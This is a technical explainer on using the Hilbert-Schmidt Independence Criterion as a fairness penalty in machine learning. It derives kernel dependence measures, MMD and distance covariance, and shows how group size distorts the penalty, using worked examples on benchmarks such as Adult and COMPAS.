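# The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion as a Fairness Penalty in Machine Learning

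## Discrimination in predictions and the idea of a dependence penalty

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) is a statistic that measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have used it as a fairness penalty by adding the HSIC between a model's predictions and a sensitive attribute to the quantity that training minimises. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which predictions should not depend. Training then penalises dependence on the attribute as well as prediction errors.

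Models fitted to past records tend to reproduce the differences between groups in those records, and lenders, employers and courts act on the models' predictions. Anti-discrimination law recognises two kinds of harm, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes for lending. Disparate treatment means using a protected characteristic, or a stand-in for it, to reach a decision. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral process produces disproportionate outcomes between groups. A dependence penalty mainly addresses disparate impact, because it acts on the predictions without changing the list of inputs.

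### Why deleting the attribute fails

The usual test case is Adult, a set of US census records hosted by the University of California, Irvine. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is sex. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than that. This difference between groups in the share of positive labels in the data, here about 20 percentage points, is the base-rate gap.

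Deleting the column for sex may not remove the discrimination. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes a test by Calders and Verwer on a part of Adult where the share of high earners was 19 points higher among men than among women. They used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as unrelated to one another within each class. With sex among the inputs, the classifier predicted high income for men more often than for women by 34 points. With sex deleted, the gap was still 28 points. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the increase from 19 to 34 points mainly to the rarity of high-earning women in the records, since classifiers tend to discard infrequent patterns to generalise. They attribute the gap that remains without the sex column to the other columns.

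The remaining columns can still reveal a sensitive attribute. Sharma found that in Adult's "relationship" field, the value "Husband" identifies a person as male and "Wife" as female. Ceccon and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sex from all the remaining columns. It reached an AUC of 0.93, which means that it would rate a randomly chosen man as likelier to be male than a randomly chosen woman 93% of the time. Features that stand in for a sensitive attribute in this way are called proxies, and they are not always obvious. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model learns that people in one postcode often default on loans. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin, even though the bank's data contain no column for race.

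Kamishima and colleagues use a simple model to show how predictions can depend on a sensitive variable that the predictor doesn't use. Let $X$ be an ordinary feature, $Y = X + \varepsilon_Y$ the target and $S = X + \varepsilon_S$ the sensitive variable, where the two noise terms are independent. A model that predicts $Y$ from $X$ doesn't use $S$, but its predictions are correlated with $S$ because both depend on $X$. If $X$ has variance 1 and the noise in $S$ has variance 0.1, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1.1}$, or about 0.95.

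One could delete the proxies too, but they often carry information that the task needs. In survey data from California, Sharma found that very low educational attainment distinguished members of one racial category. Dropping education from an income model lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. That loss is small, but it comes from removing a single column, and columns that look harmless individually can reveal the attribute in combination.

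### Three definitions of fairness

Write $\hat y$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true one and $s$ for the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity is the requirement that predictions be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction it reduces to equal rates of positive predictions:

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 0) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 1).$$

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, in percentage points. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) presents demographic parity as a stronger version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most-selected group's rate.

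Equal opportunity compares only people whose true label is positive, and its gap is the difference between groups in the share of them that the model predicts positive. Equalised odds also requires the model to predict positive at the same rate in each group among people whose true label is negative. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) states equalised odds as independence of $\hat y$ and $s$ conditional on $y$. The prediction may then depend on the attribute, but only through the true outcome.

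These definitions can give very different results. In a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with Adult's rates, 310 men and 110 women are high earners. A perfect classifier picks exactly those people, so its equal opportunity gap is zero but its demographic parity gap is 20 points. A classifier that picks the same 310 men but chooses 310 women at random satisfies demographic parity. However, it picks only about 34 of the 110 high-earning women, so its equal opportunity gap is about 69 points. Demographic parity therefore rules out the perfect classifier whenever the rate of positive labels differs by group, and it permits careless selection within a group.

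The argument for a dependence penalty rests on distrust of the labels. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) assumes that historical bias has corrupted the targets, in which case neither accuracy nor error rates computed from them are a reliable standard. Ceccon and colleagues show how such bias passes into a model through proxies. They changed 20% of the positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative, then fitted logistic regressions without the sensitive attribute as an input. On Adult, which has strong proxies for sex, the equal opportunity gap rose from 8 to 21 points. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records in which the other columns predict race only weakly (an AUC of 0.69), even changing all the labels made no significant difference. The two datasets differ in other ways,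 but when the researchers removed the strongest proxies from Adult one by one, the effect of the altered labels shrank.

Whether demographic parity is the right target depends on how much one trusts the recorded outcomes, and no statistic computed from those records can establish whether they are trustworthy.

### Equal averages are weaker than independence

Many models produce a score, such as a probability or a predicted income, to which someone later applies a cut-off. Li and colleagues call such a predictor "parity-fair" if its output is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, and "parity-fair in expectation" if its average output is the same in every group. Independence implies equal averages, but not the reverse. They warn that even if men and women have the same mean predicted income, the top 10% of predicted earners could all be of one sex.

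Two groups with the same average prediction can still be selected at very different rates. Suppose that men and women are equally numerous and that their predicted incomes are normally distributed with a mean of $40,000, but the standard deviation is $15,000 for men and $5,000 for women. The cut-off for the top 10% is then about $52,900. This is less than one standard deviation above the mean for men but more than two and a half for women, so men get more than 97% of the places.

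The distinction disappears for a yes-or-no prediction, because the average of a 0/1 variable determines its whole distribution. It returns when a penalty acts on scores and a threshold turns those scores into decisions. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) measured this on the Adult dataset for a neural network trained on the prediction loss alone. The demographic parity gap was 19.4 points at the usual threshold of 0.5, close to the base-rate gap, and 36.6 points at the threshold that made it largest.

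### The penalised objective

To train a model towards demographic parity, one minimises a sum of three terms over the candidate models $f$:

$$\min_f \;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(f) \;+\; \eta\, I\big(f(x), s\big).$$

The loss $V$ measures the prediction error on each of the $n$ training records, for instance the squared difference between prediction and target. The complexity penalty $\Omega$ keeps the model from fitting noise. The term $I$, which is HSIC in this report, measures the dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute $s$. If $s$ appears only in $I$, training requires it for every record, but the finished model can make predictions without it.

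The penalty weight $\eta$ sets how much extra loss the procedure accepts for a given reduction in dependence. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.30 and a dependence of 0.04, and another has a loss of 0.33 and a dependence of 0.01. Ignoring the complexity term, loss plus $\eta$ times dependence is the same for both models at $\eta = 1$. Below that value the first model has the lower total, and above it the second does. At $\eta = 0$ the procedure is standard training. At very large values it accepts almost any loss in return for less dependence, so it may choose a model that gives everyone the same prediction, which always has zero dependence.

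The penalty weight has no natural scale, because it has to match the units of the dependence measure. When Shkabrii and colleagues tuned an HSIC penalty on predictions, the best weight was 70 on Adult and 300 on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. They chose the setting with the smallest demographic parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the standard model's accuracy score on held-out data. Any such rule involves a judgement about how much accuracy is worth giving up.

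### Covariance and kernels

The remaining choice is the measure $I$. The simplest candidate is covariance, the average of the product of two variables minus the product of their averages. For example, two women, coded $s = 0$, might have predicted scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and two men, coded $s = 1$, scores of 0.5 and 0.7. The average product of score and code is 0.3, the average score is 0.4 and the average code is 0.5. The covariance is $0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, which is positive because the men's scores are higher.

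Covariance misses differences between groups that have the same average score. If two women score 0.4 and 0.6 and two men score 0.1 and 0.9, both groups average 0.5 and the covariance between score and sex is zero, but any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9 selects only a man. The squared scores average 0.26 for the women and 0.41 for the men, so their covariance with sex (coded 0 for women and 1 for men) is 0.0375. One way to detect more kinds of dependence is to compute covariances for more features of the score, such as its square and cube.

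A kernel does this without listing the features. It is a function that scores the similarity of two values and equals an inner product of their feature vectors, meaning the sum of the products of matching entries. The kernel $k(a,b) = ab + a^2b^2$, for example, corresponds to the feature vector $(a, a^2)$. For the scores 0.4 and 0.6 it gives $0.24 + 0.0576 = 0.2976$, exactly what one gets by writing out the vectors $(0.4, 0.16)$ and $(0.6, 0.36)$ and multiplying. The Gaussian kernel,

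$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

corresponds to infinitely many features. Its bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance over which two values count as similar. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the scores 0.4 and 0.6 have similarity 0.61, while 0.1 and 0.9 have similarity 0.0003. HSIC takes one kernel for the prediction and another for the sensitive attribute, and it adds up the squared covariances between all the features that the two kernels supply.

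### From mutual information to HSIC

The penalised objective is older than its HSIC version. Kamishima and colleagues added a dependence term to logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and chose mutual information as the measure:

$$\sum_{y,s} P(y,s)\,\ln\frac{P(y,s)}{P(y)\,P(s)}.$$

The logarithm compares how often a predicted class and a group occur together with how often they would if they were independent, so the sum is zero exactly when they are independent. To reduce computation, they estimated the rate of each class in a group by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over the group's members. As a result, if two groups have the same average probability, the penalty is zero however differently their scores are spread, and the top-10% problem returns.

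Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, kept the objective but replaced mutual information with HSIC. They objected that mutual information gave no closed-form solution and that its estimator could handle only one sensitive variable at a time. With HSIC they could penalise dependence on sex and race together, extend the method from classification to regression, and obtain the model's weights by inverting a matrix. The exact solution requires a linear kernel on the predictions, so this first version, too, equalises averages. Li and colleagues later set out the general framework, in which a Gaussian or similar kernel on the predictions captures every type of dependence, though they worked mostly with equal averages.

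HSIC is now one of many fairness penalties. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, sort these penalties into three groups: those that match prediction statistics between groups, those that align a network's internal representations, and those, including HSIC, that directly minimise the dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute. Their objective is still a loss plus a weighted fairness term. Shkabrii and colleagues (October 2026) write that HSIC has "only rarely been used for fair classification", although it can detect nonlinear dependence.

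### The datasets

Five datasets recur in the experiments on these penalties. The figures for Communities and Crime come from Ceccon and colleagues, and the rest come from Shkabrii and colleagues. Where there are more than two groups or classes, the base-rate gap is the largest gap between any two groups.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction target | Sensitive attribute | Base-rate gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
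| Adult | 45,222 people in the US census | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 19.8 |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of celebrities | The label "attractive" | Sex | 40.0 |
| UTKFace | 23,705 photographs of faces | Age, in three bands | Race, in three groups | 25.9 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 US criminal defendants | Reoffending within two years | Sex combined with age, in four groups | 26.6 |
| Communities and Crime | US communities | Low or high rate of violent crime | Race | 55.3 |

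Researchers set up the same data differently, so results from two papers on COMPAS may concern different problems. Ceccon and colleagues, for example, take race as the sensitive attribute, which gives a base-rate gap of 13 points. Some labels are also more reliable than others. Whether someone earns more than $50,000 is a fairly plain fact, while whether someone is "attractive" is an opinion. Crime records partly reflect where the police look. Ceccon and colleagues note that policing and arrests tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans.

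## How the criterion measures dependence

*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC as a general measure of dependence, twelve years before the first fairness penalty built on it. Its early uses included testing for independence and separating mixed signals into independent sources. Below, $Z$ is a model's prediction and $S$ is the sensitive attribute.

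HSIC can be written as the size of a covariance operator, as a distance between two distributions, or as an average of kernel values. All three give the same number, and the earlier example of four people is enough to check this. The two women score 0.4 and 0.6, the two men score 0.1 and 0.9, and the scores have zero covariance with sex.

### Mean embeddings and the distance between them

The feature map $\varphi$ of a kernel $k$ assigns each score a feature vector, so that $k(z,z') = \langle \varphi(z), \varphi(z')\rangle$. The earlier kernel $zz' + z^2z'^2$ has the feature map $\varphi(z) = (z, z^2)$. Any weighted sum of the features is a function of the score. For example, the weights $(1,-1)$ give the function $z - z^2$. All such functions, together with their inner product, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, possibly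 with infinitely many dimensions. "Reproducing" means that the inner product of a function $f$ with $\varphi(z)$ equals $f(z)$.

The mean embedding of a distribution is its average feature vector, $\mu = E[\varphi(Z)]$. With the features $(z, z^2)$, the women's mean embedding is $(0.5, 0.26)$ and the men's is $(0.5, 0.41)$. A mean embedding determines the average of every function in the space. Each function is a weighted sum of features, so its average is the same weighted sum of the average features: $E[f(Z)] = \langle f, \mu\rangle$.

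The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two mean embeddings. Here it is 0.15, because the embeddings differ only in their second entry. Multiplying out the squared distance gives a formula that contains only kernel values:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_0,P_1) = \|\mu_0-\mu_1\|^2 = E[k(A,A')] + E[k(B,B')] - 2E[k(A,B)],$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are independent draws from the women's distribution $P_0$, and $B$ and $B'$ are independent draws from the men's distribution $P_1$. The formula therefore also works for the Gaussian kernel. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the average similarity is 0.803 within the women, 0.500 within the men and 0.184 between the sexes. These averages include each person's similarity to themselves, which is 1. The squared MMD is therefore $0.803 + 0.500 - 2 \times 0.184$, or about 0.935.

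The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) starts from the largest difference in averages, $E[f(A)] - E[f(B)]$, over all functions $f$ in the space with norm at most 1. Since this difference equals $\langle f, \mu_0-\mu_1\rangle$, it is largest when $f$ points in the direction of $\mu_0-\mu_1$, and its value is then the distance between the embeddings. In the Gaussian example, the best function is proportional to the women's average similarity to $z$ minus the men's. This difference is 0.75 at a score of 0.5 and −0.32 at 0.1 and 0.9, so the function distinguishes middling scores from extreme ones, which is how these two groups differ.

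### The cross-covariance operator

MMD compares two groups. To handle any kind of attribute, including a continuous one such as age, HSIC also puts a kernel $l$ on the attribute, with its own feature map $\psi$. One can then compute the covariance of every feature of the prediction with every feature of the attribute and arrange the results in a matrix, with a row for each prediction feature and a column for each attribute feature. This is the cross-covariance:

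$$C = E\big[(\varphi(Z)-E\varphi(Z)) \otimes (\psi(S)-E\psi(S))\big],$$

where $\otimes$ stands for the table of all products between the entries of two vectors. With infinitely many features the table is infinite, and mathematicians speak of an operator, a rule that takes a function $g$ of the attribute and returns a function $Cg$ of the prediction. The rule satisfies

$$\langle f, Cg\rangle = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(Z), g(S)\big)$$

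for every $f$ and $g$ in the two spaces, so a single object holds all of these covariances.

The Hilbert-Schmidt norm measures the size of such an operator. For an ordinary matrix it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. HSIC is the square of this norm:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) = \|C\|_{HS}^2 = \sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varphi_i(Z),\psi_j(S)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the prediction features for the four people are $(z, z^2)$, and sex is coded as 0 for women and 1 for men, with the product $ss'$ as its kernel. The matrix has two entries, the covariances 0 and 0.0375 from the earlier calculation, so HSIC is $0.0375^2$, about 0.0014.

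Because HSIC squares the covariances, positive and negative ones can't cancel, and HSIC is never negative. Squaring also makes the penalty shrink faster than the disparity. If every covariance halves, HSIC falls to a quarter. The slope of the penalty falls in proportion to the disparity, so the penalty has a weaker effect on training as the disparity gets smaller.

### Joint distribution against random pairing

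The same number measures how far predictions and attributes are from being independent. They are independent when the joint distribution of $Z$ and $S$ equals the product of their marginals. The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of prediction and attribute. In the example, it assigns a probability of one quarter to each of the four people. The product of the marginals keeps the same scores and sexes but pairs them at random, so it assigns one eighth to each of eight combinations. These include a man who scores 0.4 and a woman who scores 0.9, though neither is in the example.

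Their MMD needs a kernel on pairs, and the natural one is the product $k(z,z')\,l(s,s')$. Its features are all the products $\varphi_i(z)\psi_j(s)$. Under the joint distribution, the average of such a feature is $E[\varphi_i(Z)\psi_j(S)]$. Under random pairing it is $E[\varphi_i(Z)]\,E[\psi_j(S)]$. The difference between these two averages is the covariance of $\varphi_i(Z)$ and $\psi_j(S)$, which is an entry of $C$. The squared distance between the two mean embeddings is thus the sum of the squared covariances, so

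$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) = \mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P_{ZS},\, P_Z P_S\big).$$

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2012) and *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (Szabó and Sriperumbudur, 2017) define HSIC as this distance, not its square. Shkabrii and colleagues define it as the squared norm, and this report does the same. A penalty weight tuned under one convention does not carry over to the other.

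### The formula in kernel values

Expanding the squared distance gives three terms. Let $(Z,S)$ and $(Z',S')$ be two people drawn independently from the population. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) = E[k(Z,Z')\,l(S,S')] + E[k(Z,Z')]\,E[l(S,S')] - 2\,E_{Z',S'}\big[E_Z k(Z,Z')\; E_S l(S,S')\big].$$

Training code works from this version, with averages over a batch of records in place of the expectations.

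For the four people, the attribute kernel $ss'$ is 1 for a pair of men and 0 for every other pair. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.2 on the scores, the product of the two kernels averages 0.1250 over all 16 ordered pairs. The score kernel averages 0.418 and the attribute kernel 0.25, so the middle term, their product, is 0.1045. Each man has an average score similarity of 0.342 to the whole group and an average attribute kernel of 0.5, while the women contribute zero. The average of these products over the four people is 0.0856, and doubling it before rounding gives the last term, 0.1711. HSIC is therefore $0.1250 + 0.1045 - 0.1711 = 0.0584$.

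*Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) gives a more compact form:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) = E\big[k_c(Z,Z')\,l_c(S,S')\big].$$

Here $k_c$ is the centred kernel, computed by subtracting the mean embedding from each feature vector before taking the inner product. Its value is positive when two people are alike relative to the population and negative when they are different. HSIC is large when people who are alike in the attribute also tend to be alike in their predictions.

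Only one of the two kernels needs to be centred. In the example, the centred attribute kernel is 0.25 for two people of the same sex and −0.25 for two people of opposite sex. The uncentred Gaussian similarities add up to 5.214 for the eight same-sex pairs and 1.474 for the eight opposite-sex pairs. The difference, multiplied by 0.25 and divided by 16, is again 0.0584.

### When zero means independence

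If $Z$ and $S$ are independent, HSIC is zero for any choice of kernels, because the expectation in the compact form splits into $E[k_c(Z,Z')]$ times $E[l_c(S,S')]$, and centring makes both of these zero. A fairness penalty also needs the converse, since training pushes HSIC towards zero and we want this to mean that the predictions have become independent of the attribute. *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019) states that HSIC is zero if and only if $f(Z)$ and $g(S)$ are uncorrelated for all $f$ and $g$ in the two kernel spaces, whereas independence requires this for all bounded continuous functions. The kernel spaces therefore have to be rich enough for the first condition to imply the second.

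The features $(z, z^2)$ can miss dependence between score and sex. Suppose half of the women score 0.3 and half score 0.7, while one man in eight scores 0.1, one in eight scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so their mean embeddings are equal and HSIC is zero. But a cut-off at 0.8 selects one man in eight and no women. Adding the cube of the score wouldn't help, because both distributions are symmetric around 0.5. The Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 0.2 detects the difference, with a squared MMD of about 0.148.

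A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings under it. Sriperumbudur and colleagues found a simple test for kernels that depend only on the difference $z - z'$. Such a kernel is a mixture of waves of different frequencies $\omega$, and the squared MMD becomes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \int \big|\hat P(\omega)-\hat Q(\omega)\big|^2\, d\Lambda(\omega),$$

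where $\hat P(\omega)$ is the average of the wave $e^{i\omega z}$ over the distribution $P$, and $\Lambda(\omega)$ is the weight that the kernel gives to each frequency. The averages $\hat P(\omega)$ at all frequencies together determine $P$. If the kernel gives weight to the whole range of frequencies, an MMD of zero forces $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ to agree everywhere, and the distributions must be the same. If the kernel leaves out a band of frequencies, two distributions can differ within that band and still have an MMD of zero.

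The frequency weights of a Gaussian kernel form another Gaussian curve, which is never zero, so the kernel is characteristic. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes that this holds at any bandwidth. The Laplace kernel, which uses the distance instead of the squared distance, is also characteristic at any bandwidth. The linear kernel, $zz'$, is not characteristic.

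A characteristic kernel guarantees only that the MMD is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. Although the Gaussian curve never reaches zero, it falls off very fast, so fine-grained differences between distributions barely affect the MMD. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD. Suppose the women's scores are spread evenly over the even hundredths from 0.00 to 0.98 and the men's over the odd hundredths from 0.01 to 0.99. The last digit always identifies a person's sex, but with a bandwidth of 0.2 the squared MMD is only about 0.0002. This is harmless for decisions made with a cut-off, since selection rates never differ by more than 2 percentage points. It matters more when the penalty acts on a network's internal representation, because a second model could learn to predict sex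 from such fine differences.

### Both kernels matter

The earliest proofs that HSIC characterises independence required the kernels to be universal, a stricter condition that works only on bounded domains. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, proved that it is enough for each of the two kernels to be characteristic and translation-invariant on its own variable. The product kernel on pairs only has to distinguish a joint distribution from the product of its own marginals, not from every other distribution. Szabó and Sriperumbudur describe a stronger result that drops translation invariance.

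HSIC can be zero for dependent variables if only one of the two kernels is characteristic. Gretton's counterexample uses points spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin, with a characteristic kernel on the horizontal coordinate and a linear kernel on the vertical one. The two coordinates are strongly dependent, because the horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one up to its sign. But the vertical coordinate averages zero at every horizontal position, and a linear kernel is sensitive only to averages, so HSIC is zero.

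The kernel on the attribute should suit how the attribute is coded. For two groups coded 0 and 1, the linear kernel $ss'$ is adequate, because the mean of a 0/1 variable determines its distribution. For three groups coded 1, 2 and 3, the linear kernel can miss dependence. If the groups are equally large and groups 1 and 3 have the same distribution of predictions, the covariance of any prediction feature with the code is zero, however different group 2 is. One-hot coding avoids this by giving each group its own 0/1 column, so that the linear kernel is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. For a continuous attribute such as age, a Gaussian kernel makes it unnecessary to sort people into bands.

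Similarly, when there are several attributes, a penalty that adds the HSIC for each one can be zero even though the predictions depend on their combination. For example, suppose that sex and race each have two groups, that all four combinations are equally common, and that a model gives positive predictions to every white woman and every Black man and to nobody else. Half of the women, half of the men and half of each racial group receive positive predictions, so the HSIC with sex and the HSIC with race are both zero, and so is their sum. HSIC between the predictions and the four combinations, coded as one-hot groups, is 0.0625 with a linear kernel on the 0/1 predictions.

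A version of HSIC for three or more variables measures how far their joint distribution is from mutual independence. When applied to prediction, sex and race, it can be positive merely because sex and race are related in the data, which no model can change. Szabó and Sriperumbudur show that characteristic kernels are no longer sufficient for this version, whereas universal kernels are.

### Distance covariance

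In statistics, Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced another dependence measure, distance covariance, in 2007. It has the same three-term formula as HSIC, but with the distance between two people's values in place of the kernel. Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur (2010), in *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance*, explored the connection but could not settle it. The original definition of distance covariance also weights frequencies, but its weights add up to infinity, so no kernel of the form $k(z-z')$ can reproduce them.

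Sejdinovic and colleagues found the answer in kernels that do not depend on the difference alone. A kernel $k$ generates the distance

$$\rho(z,z') = k(z,z) + k(z',z') - 2k(z,z'),$$

and for the ordinary distance $|z-z'|$ a suitable kernel is $\tfrac12(|z|+|z'|-|z-z'|)$. Substituting this relation into the formula for distance covariance leaves only the cross terms, each with a factor of −2. The other terms depend on one person's value alone, and these drop out because the joint distribution and the product of the marginals agree on each variable separately. Squared distance covariance is therefore four times HSIC with the matching kernels. For the four people it is 0.0375, and HSIC with the distance kernel on the scores is 0.0094.

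*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using an independence criterion based on random functions. A fairness penalty that uses distance covariance is thus an HSIC penalty with a particular kernel. One advantage of this kernel is that it has no bandwidth to choose.

### Two groups, one of them rare

Most fairness benchmarks have two groups, and HSIC then takes a very simple form. Let a share $p$ of people belong to group 1 and the rest to group 0, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean embeddings of the two groups' predictions. The overall mean embedding is $p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0$. With $S$ coded 0 or 1 and a linear kernel on it, the cross-covariance has a single column:

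$$C = E[\varphi(Z)S] - E[\varphi(Z)]\,E[S] = p\mu_1 - p\big(p\mu_1+(1-p)\mu_0\big) = p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Taking the squared norm gives

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) = p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_0,P_1).$$

In the running example $p$ is 0.5, and $0.0625 \times 0.935$ is 0.0584, as before.

Other codings multiply this by a constant, the squared distance between the feature vectors of the two codes. One-hot coding gives the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose squared distance is 2, so HSIC doubles. Coding the groups as −1 and 1 multiplies it by 4. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 on a 0/1 code multiplies it by about 0.79. The penalty still measures the same thing, but the same penalty weight in two papers may correspond to quite different penalty strengths.

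The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is a more serious matter, because it depends on the data. It is largest for equal groups and falls quickly as one of them becomes rare:

| Share of the smaller group | Factor on MMD² | Times smaller than for equal groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.0441 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.0256 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 0.00226 | 28 |
| 1% | 0.000098 | 638 |

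The same disparity between the two groups' predictions thus produces a penalty 28 times smaller when one group makes up 5% of the data than when the groups are equal. This is reasonable for a measure of dependence in a population, since most pairs of people come from the same group when the other group is small. But it is a poor match for demographic parity, which compares selection rates regardless of group size.

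A low HSIC is weaker evidence of fairness when a group is rare. Suppose that the prediction is a probability, that HSIC is computed with a linear kernel on the prediction and one-hot coding of two groups, and that its value is 0.0001. If the groups are the same size, their average predictions differ by 2.8 percentage points. If one group makes up 5% of the data, they differ by 14.9 points.

How much this weakens a trained model's fairness depends on the loss as well. The loss is an average over records, so changing the predictions for a small group costs little. Take squared error and a linear kernel on the predictions, with groups coded 0 and 1, and suppose that training can shift each group's predictions up or down freely. Let $d$ be the gap between the groups' average predictions under standard training. The cheapest way to reduce it to $r$ adds $p(1-p)(d-r)^2$ to the loss, and the penalty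 is $\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2r^2$. The sum is smallest at

$$r = \frac{d}{1+\eta\,p(1-p)}.$$

With a penalty weight of 20, about 17% of the gap remains if the groups are equal in size, and 51% remains if one group makes up 5% of the data. Matching the balanced result in the second case would take a weight about 5.3 times larger, not 28 times. If the model can't separate the groups well enough to shift their predictions independently, closing the gap increases prediction error more.

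One remedy for two groups is to divide HSIC by $p^2(1-p)^2$, which gives the squared MMD between the groups. Li and colleagues recommend a normalised HSIC because the plain version depends on the scale of the variables. Their version is only a partial correction, since it divides out the variance of a 0/1 attribute, $p(1-p)$, and leaves a second factor of $p(1-p)$. A rare group contributes few records to each training batch, so its estimated mean embedding is noisy, and either correction amplifies that noise.

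With more than two groups the weights become stranger. Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, proved that for a discrete attribute with one-hot coding, HSIC is a weighted sum of the discrepancies between pairs of groups, with weights that depend on the group frequencies. Working these out for groups $a$ and $b$ gives a weight on their squared MMD of

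$$p_a p_b\Big(p_a+p_b-\sum_g p_g^2\Big).$$

With a linear kernel on the predictions and an indicator kernel on group membership, HSIC is a weighted sum of the squared gaps between each pair of groups' average predictions. With only two groups, whose shares are $p$ and $1-p$, the weight is $2p^2(1-p)^2$. With two rare groups and one large one, the weight on the gap between the rare groups is negative, so widening that gap can lower HSIC. Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority and 5% to each of two minorities. If a model's average prediction for both minorities is one unit above the majority's, HSIC is 0.012. If it is one unit above for one minority and one unit below for the other, HSIC falls to 0.005, although the largest gap between groups has doubled. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that a small HSIC still limits the largest gap between any two groups' average outputs, but the constant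 in their bound can be as large as $\sqrt2$ divided by the share of the smallest group.

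## The linear kernel as a squared cross-covariance

Linear HSIC, the simplest version of the criterion, uses the linear kernel for both the prediction and the sensitive attribute. Several fairness penalties are equivalent to it, though their designers never mention kernels. The linear kernel's feature map leaves each value unchanged, so the cross-covariance operator is a matrix of covariances between the model's outputs and the columns that encode the attribute.

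### From pairs of people to one matrix

Suppose a model gives $K$ outputs for each of $n$ people, and $G$ columns code the attribute. Put the outputs in a matrix $\mathbf Z$ and the codes in a matrix $\mathbf S$, with one row per person, and subtract from each column its average to get $\tilde{\mathbf Z}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf S}$. The centred linear kernel between two people is the inner product of their rows. HSIC averages the product of the two centred kernels over all $n^2$ ordered pairs:

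$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(\tilde z_i\cdot\tilde z_j)(\tilde s_i\cdot\tilde s_j) = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\tilde{\mathbf Z}\tilde{\mathbf Z}^\top\tilde{\mathbf S}\tilde{\mathbf S}^\top\big) = \Big\|\frac1n\tilde{\mathbf Z}^\top\tilde{\mathbf S}\Big\|_F^2 .$$

The last step holds because moving the last factor to the front doesn't change a trace, and $\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf A^\top\mathbf A)$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\mathbf A$, which is its squared Frobenius norm. The matrix $\tilde{\mathbf Z}^\top\tilde{\mathbf S}/n$ is the cross-covariance matrix. Pérez-Suay and colleagues used this form for their linear model and noted that it is zero exactly when predictions and attribute have no "second-order dependence", meaning that all the covariances between them are zero.

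With one score and a 0/1 attribute, the matrix has a single entry. If a share $p$ of people are in group 1, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the groups' mean scores, the two-group identity becomes

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z,S)^2 = \big[p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)\big]^2 .$$

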